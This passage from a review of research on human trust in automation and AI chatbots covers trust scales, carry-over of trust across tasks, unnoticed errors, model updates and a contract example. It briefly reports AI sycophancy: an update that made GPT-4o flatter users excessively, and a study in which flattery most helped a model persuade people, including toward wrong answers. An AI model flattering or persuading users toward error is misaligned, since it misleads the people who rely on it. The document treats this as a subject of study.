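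Claims about a relationship with the user were the most consistently harmful, lowering both cognitive and affective trust and making the chatbot seem less likable and humanlike. An unearned claim of friendship probably sounds false, and people may reasonably doubt the chatbot's other statements as a result. This fits McAllister's account, since managers with no evidence that a colleague is reliable may also see his friendliness as an attempt to win them over.

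But strangers' reactions to a simulated companion are weak evidence about people who have talked to their own companion for a year. In longer studies, the choice of participants matters a great deal. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier research in which 118 people had seven five-minute chats with the chatbot Mitsuku over three weeks. At the end, they did not report seeing it as a friend. They had talked to it for 35 minutes in total, on the researchers' instructions, and Mitsuku predates current language models.

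*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. The study tracked how intensively people used chatbots and how much they disclosed to them, but neither measures affective trust. People may confide in a character because they feel close to it, because they think the company will keep their secrets, or because they have nobody else to tell.

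*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) has a design better suited to the question. People who already had AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for a month and rated it after each session. The researchers then compared these ratings with the participants' ratings of their own companions. A similar study could test McAllister's idea that affective trust outlasts the cognitive trust it grew from by measuring both kinds and having the chatbot make an obvious mistake in the third week. If the idea is right, cognitive trust should fall at once, while affective trust should barely change among people who had already grown attached to the chatbot.

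### One attitude or two

Some evidence suggests that cognitive and affective trust are a single attitude. The two correlated at 0.63 among McAllister's managers and about 0.77 among Yazan's participants. In *CompanionSim*, frequent users of AI had more of both kinds of trust, by similar amounts (0.45 and 0.51). Warmth also raises judged competence and competence raises judged warmth, as one would expect if people answered every question from a general impression of the chatbot. According to Psych Safety's page on *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, a 2023 review by Legood and colleagues concluded that McAllister's questionnaire scales do not adequately separate cognitive from affective bases of trust.

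Cognitive and affective trust can be strongly correlated and still be distinct if something can change one without changing the other. In the experiments, the robot dog's competence affected cognitive trust but not affective trust, and Gemini's show of shared feeling increased closeness but not trust. In the surveys in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, affective trust and trust in competence also formed separate factors.

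This shows that feeling close to a machine differs from thinking it competent, but it is less clear that the closeness is a kind of trust. On Lee and See's definition, trust concerns whether an agent will help a person reach her goals. A user may be fond of a chatbot that she would never ask about her medication, so she feels affection for it without trusting it for that purpose. Calling this affection "affective trust" encourages researchers to expect effects on reliance that they have mostly not found.

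Cognitive and affective trust are harder to separate with a companion chatbot, because its purpose is to comfort the user. One statement in the affective factor of those surveys was that AI is "competent and effective in providing emotional support", which is a judgement of performance. If a lonely user expects her companion to make her feel better, and it reliably does, her trust in it as a source of comfort is well calibrated. Her belief that it cares about her may still be wrong, and years of reliable comfort would not correct that belief.

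## Whether questionnaires find the dimensions the models name

A model that divides trust into parts can be tested with questionnaires. If users judge a machine's performance, process and purpose separately, their answers about performance should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers about process or purpose. If they don't, the three terms may describe researchers' thinking about trust better than users'.

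Suppose a researcher asks many operators six questions about a pump controller, two on each of the three bases of trust. The table uses invented numbers to show how pairs of answers might correlate if operators distinguish the three bases, and if they answer every question from one general impression.

| Pair of questions | Three factors | One factor |
|---|---|---|
| Both about performance | 0.71 | 0.70 |
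| Both about process | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Both about purpose | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Performance and process | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Performance and purpose | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Process and purpose | 0.30 | 0.71 |

Real answers usually fall between these patterns, because factors can correlate. In the three-factor column, the factors correlate at about 0.43 (0.30 divided by 0.70). If two factors correlated at 0.97, questions from different groups would correlate at about 0.68, barely below the 0.70 for questions from the same group, and there would be little reason to treat the factors as separate.

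Researchers use exploratory factor analysis to look for groups of questionnaire items without specifying the groups in advance. In confirmatory factor analysis, they propose a grouping and check how well it reproduces the correlations between items.

### Twelve statements from a list of words

The most widely used scale did not start from a model of trust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, began with the words people associate with trust. The work appeared in a journal in 2000, and had three stages:

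1. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words and described trust and distrust in their own terms. This produced a list of 96 words.
2. Another 120 people rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust. Some thought about trust between people, some about trust in automation and some about trust in general.
3. Thirty people rated the similarity of 30 of the words, two at a time, which took 435 comparisons each.

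Jian and colleagues then grouped similar words and turned the groups into 12 statements, which users rate from 1 to 7. The statement "The system is reliable" came from a group that included "honesty", "friendship" and "love".

"Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the five words closest to trust, whether the trust was in people or in automation. This gives some support to Muir's decision to borrow her terms from research on couples. But people can mean the same thing by trust in a person and trust in a machine, and still develop that trust in different ways.

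Jian and colleagues called the scale a proposal that needed validation. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires, were unsure whether anyone had tested the scale's statements, because the studies tested only words.

### Scales that start from theory

Madsen and Gregor (2000) combined earlier theories with factors suggested by experienced computer users. Their 25 questions cover a system's reliability, technical competence and understandability, and the user's faith in it and personal attachment to it.

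Chancey and colleagues (2017) adapted this scale to Lee and See's model by treating reliability as performance, understandability as process and faith as purpose. The last pairing is the least convincing, because faith in a computer's advice is not a belief about why someone built the computer.

Moritz Körber's 2019 questionnaire combines the 1995 model of Mayer and colleagues with Lee and See's. He started with 57 questions on six dimensions, one of which was the intention of the developers. According to his notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Trust in automation questionnaire*, no factor emerged for that dimension, and later researchers might drop it. This is a problem for both models, since a machine's purpose or benevolence would most naturally come from its developers' intentions. But people who know nothing about the developers can only guess at their intentions, and guesses may not form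 a factor even if real knowledge would. The review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) notes that Körber did not test the factors a second time and added two questions after the analysis.

### Two scales, two kinds of trust

If the scales by Jian and Chancey both measure trust in automation, people who score high on one should score high on the other. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, checked this with answers from 129 students who had used an imperfect alert system in one of four flight-simulator experiments. Their multilevel analysis separated differences between students from trial-to-trial changes in each student's answers.

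Performance, process and purpose formed three factors in Chancey's scale, and trust and distrust formed two in Jian's. The two scales were only weakly related. Jian's trust statements predicted all three of Chancey's factors to a small or medium extent, but the distrust statements predicted none of them.

This is the best questionnaire evidence for Lee and See's three bases, though Chancey was one of the researchers and all four experiments used the same simple alert system. It supports Muir's three terms about as well, since they roughly match these bases. The number of factors doesn't show whether trust develops in a fixed order.

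Because the scales are only weakly linked, a researcher asking whether workload affects trust could get a different answer depending on which scale they use. In one of the experiments, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust than those who did two, but only on Jian's scale. In another, a heavier task load changed trust on Chancey's scale but not on Jian's.

### Is distrust the opposite of trust?

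Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the words' average ratings for trust and distrust correlated at about −0.95. This finding concerns what the words mean, and doesn't show whether a person can feel trust and distrust at the same time. People would probably rate words for joy and sorrow as opposites too, but a parent can feel both at a daughter's wedding.

A better test is whether people who trust a particular machine more also distrust it less. In *To Trust or Distrust AI* (first titled *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) had 1,485 people in the United States each watch a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, and rate each AI on Jian's scale. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot said that the sky was brown, and the failing car seemed not to slow down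 for a pedestrian.

A single factor fitted the answers badly. Two factors, trust and distrust, fitted better, but one measure of misfit was still 0.103, above the researchers' target of less than 0.06. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, but this exaggerates how strongly they are related because it combines ratings of good and bad systems. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

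The correlation could be so far from −1 for at least three reasons. The first, which Scharowski and colleagues favour, is that trust and distrust may be separate attitudes. Their example is a user who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its scientific references. However, that user has different opinions about two tasks, which Lee and See would call functional specificity. To show that the attitudes are separate, she would have to trust and distrust the chatbot for the same task.

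The split may also come from the wording. The five distrust statements are all negative and come first. Someone who tends to agree with whatever she reads will score high on both trust and distrust, which weakens the correlation between them. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that wording could produce two factors, and Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, had already left open whether distrust was only an artefact of measurement.

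They point out that pleasant feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, whereas the two correlations should be the same size if trust and distrust are opposites. But the scale for pleasant feelings also consists of positive words, so a habit of agreeing with positive words could explain the difference too.

The statements also differ in content. The distrust statements are mostly about deception, bad intent and harm, while the trust statements are mostly about dependability. A user can find a chatbot unreliable without thinking it deceives her, so the two factors may partly reflect the difference between judging motive and judging ability.

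Researchers could separate these explanations by writing positive and negative versions of every statement, such as "The system is undependable" and "The system is free of deception". If the answers still grouped by positive and negative wording, the split would be an artefact. If they grouped by topic, the split would be closer to the 1995 model's distinction between ability and integrity.

The choice affects how researchers calculate a score. The usual method reverses the distrust ratings and averages all 12. A newcomer who answers 2 to every statement then scores 3.7, and an experienced user who answers 6 to every statement scores 4.3. The scores are close, even though the newcomer has hardly any opinion and the experienced user either has strong reasons both to trust and to distrust or simply agreed with everything. Scharowski and colleagues recommend scoring trust and distrust separately.

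*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found two factors but kept the single score. The statement about being wary of the system belonged partly to both factors. The single score was 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations lower for AI that performed badly, and also much lower for AI that lacked integrity. A single score can therefore detect an obviously bad system, but it cannot show what users think is wrong with it.

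### Scales for generative AI

Newer scales add questions about warmth, privacy and sources. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* presents the Human-AI Trust Scale, which researchers cut from 72 questions to 22 using answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States, then tested on another 1,426. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* describes a ten-question scale based on a survey of 934 people. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness in large language models*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, describes an eight-question scale, PT-LLM-8, and a survey of 752 people in the UK about the language model they mainly used. *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) retested the older Trust in AI Scale by Choung and colleagues.

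| Scale | What the questions covered at the start | Factors in the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI Scale | Competence, benevolence, integrity | Functionality trust; human-like trust |
| Human-AI Trust Scale | Trust in AI as a tool and as a partner | Competence trust; affective trust; benevolence and integrity; perceived risk |
| Chinese scale | Competence, benevolence, integrity, emotional responsiveness, transparency | Instrumental; relational; transparency-grounded |
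| PT-LLM-8 | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability, compliance with laws | One |

None of these scales separated benevolence from integrity. In the Trust in AI Scale, the two correlated at 0.966, so the researchers merged them. In the Chinese survey, both integrity questions and two of the three benevolence questions grouped with competence, while the third grouped with warmth. The researchers dropped the four integrity and benevolence questions that grouped with competence.

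These results are evidence against using the 1995 model's three qualities as three separate ratings of AI. They are weaker evidence against the model itself, because it is about trust in people and its developers expected benevolence and integrity to overlap early in a relationship. The Human-AI Trust Scale is also a weak test of whether benevolence and integrity are distinct. Most of its questions on the two qualities are about whether a user could confide in the AI without being exposed or ridiculed, and none is about whether the AI keeps its word.

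A better test would give people a reason to rate benevolence and integrity differently. For example, a chatbot that tells a nervous student her weak essay is excellent might seem kind but dishonest. If users' ratings of its benevolence and integrity still rose and fell together, they would probably not be distinguishing the two.

Questionnaires give more support to the distinction between affective and cognitive trust. Affective trust and competence trust correlated at 0.59 in the Human-AI Trust Scale, and about 6% of respondents rated AI highly for competence but felt distant from it. However, some of this separation comes from the method. Scale makers usually remove questions that belong to two factors, so the factors look more distinct in the finished scale than in the original answers.

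Four of the five statements in the perceived-risk factor are Jian's distrust statements, such as "The AI is deceptive". In the 1995 model, perceived risk covers dangers other than the trustee, so this factor does not test that part of the model. It also has the problem of negative wording. The researchers took a group with high trust and high perceived risk as evidence that trust and distrust can coexist. But the group made up only 3.7% of the sample, or about 53 people, and some of them may have agreed with nearly every statement.

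Wording may also explain the transparency factor in the Chinese scale. All three of its statements begin "I would trust generative AI tools more if", so agreeing with them shows what would raise a user's trust, not how much the user already has. A sceptic who wants sources gets a higher trust score for saying so. When the researchers analysed the three factors together, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often.

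PT-LLM-8 has only one question for each quality, and a factor needs several, so privacy could not have formed its own factor even if users clearly distinguished it from truthfulness. The scale's single factor therefore does not establish that users have just one general opinion of a language model's trustworthiness. But the questions could have formed broader groups, such as one for accuracy and robustness and another for fairness and privacy, and they did not. This is some evidence against a sharp division between ability and integrity.

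Yankouskaya and colleagues deliberately asked about perceived trustworthiness rather than trust. The qualities they asked about come from TrustLLM, a framework that tests language models on more than 30 datasets. Researchers could therefore compare users' ratings of a model's truthfulness or fairness with its test results, which would bring a questionnaire much closer to measuring calibration.

### What factors cannot show about causes

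If users' ratings of a chatbot's competence and honesty always rise and fall together, one general attitude may determine both. Alternatively, users may infer honesty from competence, or a news story about invented references may have lowered both ratings. A factor analysis could find a single factor in all three cases.

Finding separate factors also does not show which of them affect reliance. Users may have distinct beliefs about a machine's purpose that make no difference to whether they rely on it. Chancey and colleagues went beyond factor analysis by varying how often an alert system made mistakes. Trust ratings helped explain why false alarms made people less likely to respond to an alert, but not how people behaved when the system was silent.

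Yamani and colleagues also cite a 2016 analysis by Chancey in which effects on people's responses to alerts ran from performance to process to purpose, an order that resembles the one Muir predicted. But Chancey chose the order of the steps, and a different order might fit the same ratings, as with trust and usefulness in the technology acceptance model.

Experiments can show more by changing one thing about a machine and recording which ratings change, as Lee and Moray did in 1992. In one of the flight-simulator experiments, a more demanding task lowered students' ratings of the alert system's performance and process but not of its purpose. This is further evidence that the bases are distinct. However, the students rated the system's performance lower even though its accuracy stayed at 70%.

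## What general-purpose chatbots change, from 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Models of trust in automation had grown out of work with simpler machines, such as the pasteurizer's pump. The pump did one job, its faults were visible, it behaved consistently enough for operators to learn how reliable it was, and it did not try to persuade anyone. General-purpose chatbots differ from it in all four respects.

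### One voice for every task

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, distrust of one controller did not spread to the others. But in later flight and drone simulations, one faulty aid usually lowered trust in the reliable ones too.

Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, tested whether this depends on a system's voice. Their 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half the students had one assistant for all four rooms, and the rest had a different assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. All the lights worked for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living-room lights failed 40% of the time, while the lights in the other rooms kept working.

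| Trust, out of 100 | Before the faults | After the faults |
|---|---|---|
| One voice: living room | 47 | 21 |
| One voice: other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 |
| Four voices: living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four voices: other rooms (average) | 45 | 42 |

In the one-voice group, the failure changed trust in every room, but trust in the working rooms rose, perhaps because they looked good by comparison. Students may also have been slowly learning that those rooms worked, but the four-voice group saw the same performance and its trust did not rise. The number of voices had no significant effect on how students used the system, though average use of the working rooms rose from 34% to 51% in the one-voice group and barely changed in the four-voice group.

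A chatbot answers in the same voice whatever the task, so an error in one task may well change how much users trust it with others. The experiment does not show whether that trust would rise or fall. The lighting assistant also announced which room had failed, whereas a chatbot that misreads a document seldom points out where it went wrong.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested whether people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over between tasks. In the study, 240 US adults used what appeared to be a single AI assistant to judge grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time for grammar, 60% for trips and 90% for pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each of ten trials per task, and estimated how likely the AI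 was to be right next time.

People who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher, or 4 by a simpler analysis. At 3 points per 10, someone who ended at 90 would start the next task about 18 points higher than someone who ended at 30. A tendency to give high estimates for everything may explain part of this link, but not all of it, because chance decided which task came first and the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate when the analysis left out participants' own previous estimates.

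Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. If one system does all three tasks, success at one is some evidence of its general quality. The carry-over becomes harmful when the system's accuracy varies more between tasks than the user realizes. The scripted accuracies are also a poor guide to real products. Judging whether a sentence is grammatically correct is a two-way choice, so an AI that is right 30% of the time does worse than random guessing, and current language models are far better at grammar than that.

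Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) found much less generalization in an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, which collected 18,972 judgements about pairs of questions. People estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate. They left it unchanged for most randomly chosen pairs. Participants saw only one answer, whereas those in the study by Biswas and colleagues saw ten per task. Seeing a single error may therefore have very little effect on what people expect in a task that looks unrelated, while seeing a run of errors may have more.

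People's sense of which tasks are related can also mislead them. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees it handle the advanced problems will naturally give it the basic ones. In their simulations of high-stakes cases, larger models of the time, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because people expected too much of the larger models.

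Chatbots that act for users add another way to trust a system in one respect but not in another. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, points out that how well an agent does its work and whether it stays within what the user has authorized can diverge. A student might trust an agent to write a good email but not to wait for her permission before sending it. "Integrity" therefore has a more concrete meaning for an agent than for a chatbot that only answers questions.

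### Errors that users do not see

Nearly every trust model predicts that trust will fall after a failure, but only if the user notices the failure. Language models state invented facts as fluently as true ones, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified a chatbot's output completely but had accepted its summaries uncritically. Participants in *Critical or Compliant?* found missing steps in a model's reasoning harder to detect than other errors, and their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict.

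*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared users who learned the right answers with users who did not. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The researchers used the fifth conversation to measure how much participants had come to rely on the model.

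When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two models were equally persuasive. Reliance was high from the beginning and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors, whereas operators in the older models of trust build up trust as a machine proves reliable.

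The questions were hard enough that students in a pretest got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. A lawyer reading a summary of a familiar kind of contract would notice more mistakes. On the other hand, no popular chatbot is wrong every time, and occasional errors among good answers may be harder to notice than constant ones.

These results undermine the assumption that people learn how well a machine performs by using it. They do not refute Lee and See or Hoff and Bashir, who tied trust to how well a machine *seems* to perform.

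Trust can even grow when users have little way to tell whether the advice is good. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful with each session, and became more willing to follow its advice. From the first day to the last, perceived competence rose by about 0.6 times the typical day-to-day variation in one person's ratings. Some versions of the chatbot used personal information about the user and one did not, but this made little difference to how perceptions changed.

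Participants came to think the chatbot was more competent, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. The rise in perceived competence looks like an effect of familiarity, but every group used a chatbot, so some of it could have come from answering the same questions each day. About 10% of those who started also dropped out, and they may have liked the chatbot less.

### A product that changes under the same name

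The equations of Lee and Moray and of Gao and Lee describe how trust adjusts to a machine's performance over time. This adjustment works best if performance stays stable for long enough. Suppose a user checks 20 of a chatbot's answers and finds 18 correct. Its true accuracy could still plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. By the time she has checked enough answers to narrow that range, the company may have replaced the model.

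People also learn slowly. In a study by Biswas and colleagues, even with feedback after every trial, participants revised their estimates only about half as far as required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

ChatGPT changed noticeably at least twice in 2025, according to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In April, an update made GPT-4o flatter users so much that many found it unusable, and OpenAI withdrew the change after a week. In August, the company released GPT-5 and emphasized that it invented fewer facts. Many users complained that it did not behave like GPT-4o.

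*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) measured reactions to new models in Reddit posts from October 2022 to December 2025. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the positive share fell by 3.5 points. Complaints eased after GPT-5.1. When Anthropic released Claude 4, the negative share fell by 10.5 points. *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) found a much smaller reaction to GPT-5, with a sentiment score falling from 0.479 to 0.435.

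Sentiment is only a rough guide to trust. The largest negative shift that Rahimzadeh and colleagues found, 16 points, followed the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, largely because demand was so high that users could not get through. Their annoyance at the outage is little indication of whether they believed R1's answers.

Users in Lai's (2026) study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, described GPT-4o as a dependable partner around which they had organized their work. One wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyzed posts demanding GPT-4o's return and found that "trust and relational continuity" was the largest category, with 23% of all the reasons given. That category also covers emotional support and a sense of safety, so it is closer to affective trust than to a judgement of accuracy.

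Trust seems to depend on more than accuracy. A model that invented fewer facts did not gain trust, and *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often kept their trust even when an update made a system worse. Both results make sense if people respond to the changes they can see. They can notice a new tone in the first reply, but may take months to notice a change in the error rate.

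Slow learning can also lead to disuse. Someone who caught a chatbot inventing references in 2023 may still refuse to use its much more accurate successors. The studies of Reddit cannot show how common this is, because different people post before and after a release. Researchers would need to follow the same users through an update, measure the chatbot's accuracy on those users' tasks before and after, and tell only some of them that the model had changed.

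### A machine that argues its case

Unlike a faulty pump, a chatbot can keep giving reasons for a wrong answer for as long as the user objects. Users might therefore trust a chatbot with a poor record because its arguments are persuasive, contrary to the prediction that trust will follow a machine's record.

Jones and colleagues compared participants who had a conversation with the model with others who saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than hints. But a good record did not increase the model's persuasiveness significantly more in conversation than in hints, so people may learn whether to believe a chatbot much as they learn whether to believe a simple indicator. Feedback also had a stronger effect than argument. Participants who had seen the record of the model that was always wrong mostly ignored it, even though it could argue as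 freely as the others.

In another of the experiments, all participants received feedback and discussed the questions with either a language model or a human adviser. The model persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. A good record also helped the model more than it helped the humans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally hold machines to a harsher standard.

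Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Some of that association may be reverse causation, because a model can more easily praise a person who is already starting to agree with it. The reaction to GPT-4o's April update suggests that flattery has limits once users notice it. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems resisted persuasion best, which is consistent with their using Lee and See's analytic route.

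### Proposals for new models

Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues argue in *Ties of Trust* (2025) that earlier models run in only one direction, usually from the machine's qualities to the user's trust. They propose a bowtie-shaped model. One side is the user, with her background, ideology and perceptions, and the other is everything she might trust: AI as a field, the scientists involved, the product and the organizations behind it. The knot represents the relationships within and between the two sides.

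A study tried out the model with 29 people, mostly students, and a tool that used ChatGPT to analyse Greek political speeches. Participants distinguished between trustees, worrying that the data journalists who checked the results might be politically biased but not that political scientists might be. When offered the original speech, 27 of the 29 opened it. Some did so because they distrusted the analysis and others because they were curious, so checking is an imperfect sign of distrust.

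Paraschou and colleagues also concluded that human involvement significantly increases trust. Participants rated the accuracy of two charts from 1 to 5. Among those who heard that people had checked the second chart, the average rating rose from 2.93 for the first chart to 3.93 for the second. But it also rose from 2.86 to 3.50 among those who thought ChatGPT had produced both. Human checking can therefore explain only about 0.36 points of the increase, and with about 15 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

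The bowtie's main contribution is its list of possible trustees, which most questionnaires about chatbots combine into one. It doesn't predict which trustee will matter most or what will happen after an error, so it is hard to see what result would count against it.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines opinion in about 230,000 Reddit posts on generative AI from November 2022 to June 2025. People labelled a sample of the posts, and a language model then labelled them all. The model labelled 31% as expressing trust, 26% distrust, 1% both and the rest neither. Trust stayed slightly more common than distrust throughout, and opinion showed no sign of settling. Most of the writers based their judgement on their own experience with AI, as models of learned trust would predict.

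About 95% of the posts expressing trust referred to competence, and only 11% to integrity. The language models were poor at recognizing integrity, and human labellers often disagreed about it, so the low figure only tentatively suggests that the moral qualities in the 1995 model matter little in everyday discussion of AI. The figure of 1% for posts expressing both trust and distrust is probably too low, because people found both in 3% of the sample, and in testing the language model recognized only 15% of such posts. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence against the view that trust and distrust can coexist.

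Some of what Pessianzadeh and colleagues counted as trust may be enjoyment. In one of their example posts, a user says they love having ChatGPT explain technical matters as if to a medieval noble. Still, the analysis shows what people say about AI when no researcher has asked them, which a questionnaire cannot do.

### One contract, two tasks

Suppose a homeowner has a contract for a new kitchen. The builder owes her $200 for each day of delay after a five-day grace period. She asks a chatbot to summarize the contract, and the summary leaves out the grace period. Her sister reads the contract and points out the omission. The builder then finishes 12 days late, and the homeowner must decide whether to let the same chatbot calculate the penalty. The correct answer is (12 − 5) × $200 = $1,400. If the chatbot leaves out the grace period again, its answer will be $2,400.

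Some loss of trust in the calculation is reasonable, because the chatbot has to read the same clause to calculate correctly. If the omission lowers her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy at summaries by 20 points, the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues found would lower her starting estimate for the calculation by about 6 to 9 points. But the results of Vafa and colleagues suggest that a single error might have no effect if she sees arithmetic as unrelated to reading. Her reaction might also depend on other factors in the older models.

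| Model | Prediction for the calculation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Muir's stages | A new user loses more trust than a long-term user whose trust rests on faith | The loss is smaller after longer use |
| Trust against self-confidence | She does the calculation herself if her trust falls below her confidence in her own ability to do it | People with equal trust choose differently according to their self-confidence |
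| Ability, benevolence and integrity | She loses little trust if she blames its reading ability, and more if the chatbot had claimed to list every term | The false claim increases the loss |
| All-or-none view of machines | She loses more trust than she would after the same slip by a human assistant | The label "human" reduces the loss |
| Technology acceptance | She is less inclined to use the chatbot if it now seems less useful | Intention falls along with perceived usefulness |
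| Performance, process and purpose | Her loss depends on whether she thinks the same process does both tasks | Learning that a separate calculator does the arithmetic reduces the loss |
| Three layers | The error causes a lasting loss, and the money at stake a temporary one | Part of the loss disappears when the stakes fall |
| Cognitive and affective trust | She doubts its competence but still feels close to it | Attached users forgive the error more readily |

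An experiment could test several of these predictions at once. Most participants would receive a contract summary that omits the grace period and then learn of the omission, while a control group would receive a correct summary of the same contract. Before the second task, a calculation, participants would rate their trust in the chatbot to do it and their confidence in doing it themselves, then choose whether to delegate it. The researchers would randomly assign who saw the false claim to have listed every term and who learned that a separate calculator would do the arithmetic.

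If the false claim increased the loss of trust but the calculator made no difference, the result would favour the 1995 model over Lee and See's. The opposite result would favour Lee and See's. If trust fell by about the same amount in every group that had seen the error, users would seem to have one general impression of the chatbot, and a simple carry-over rule would describe them better than either model.

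All these predictions assume that someone notices the omission. If nobody does, the homeowner has no reason under any of the models to trust the chatbot less. She may well accept the $2,400 figure and ask the builder for $1,000 too much, and his reply will then probably be her first feedback on the summary.
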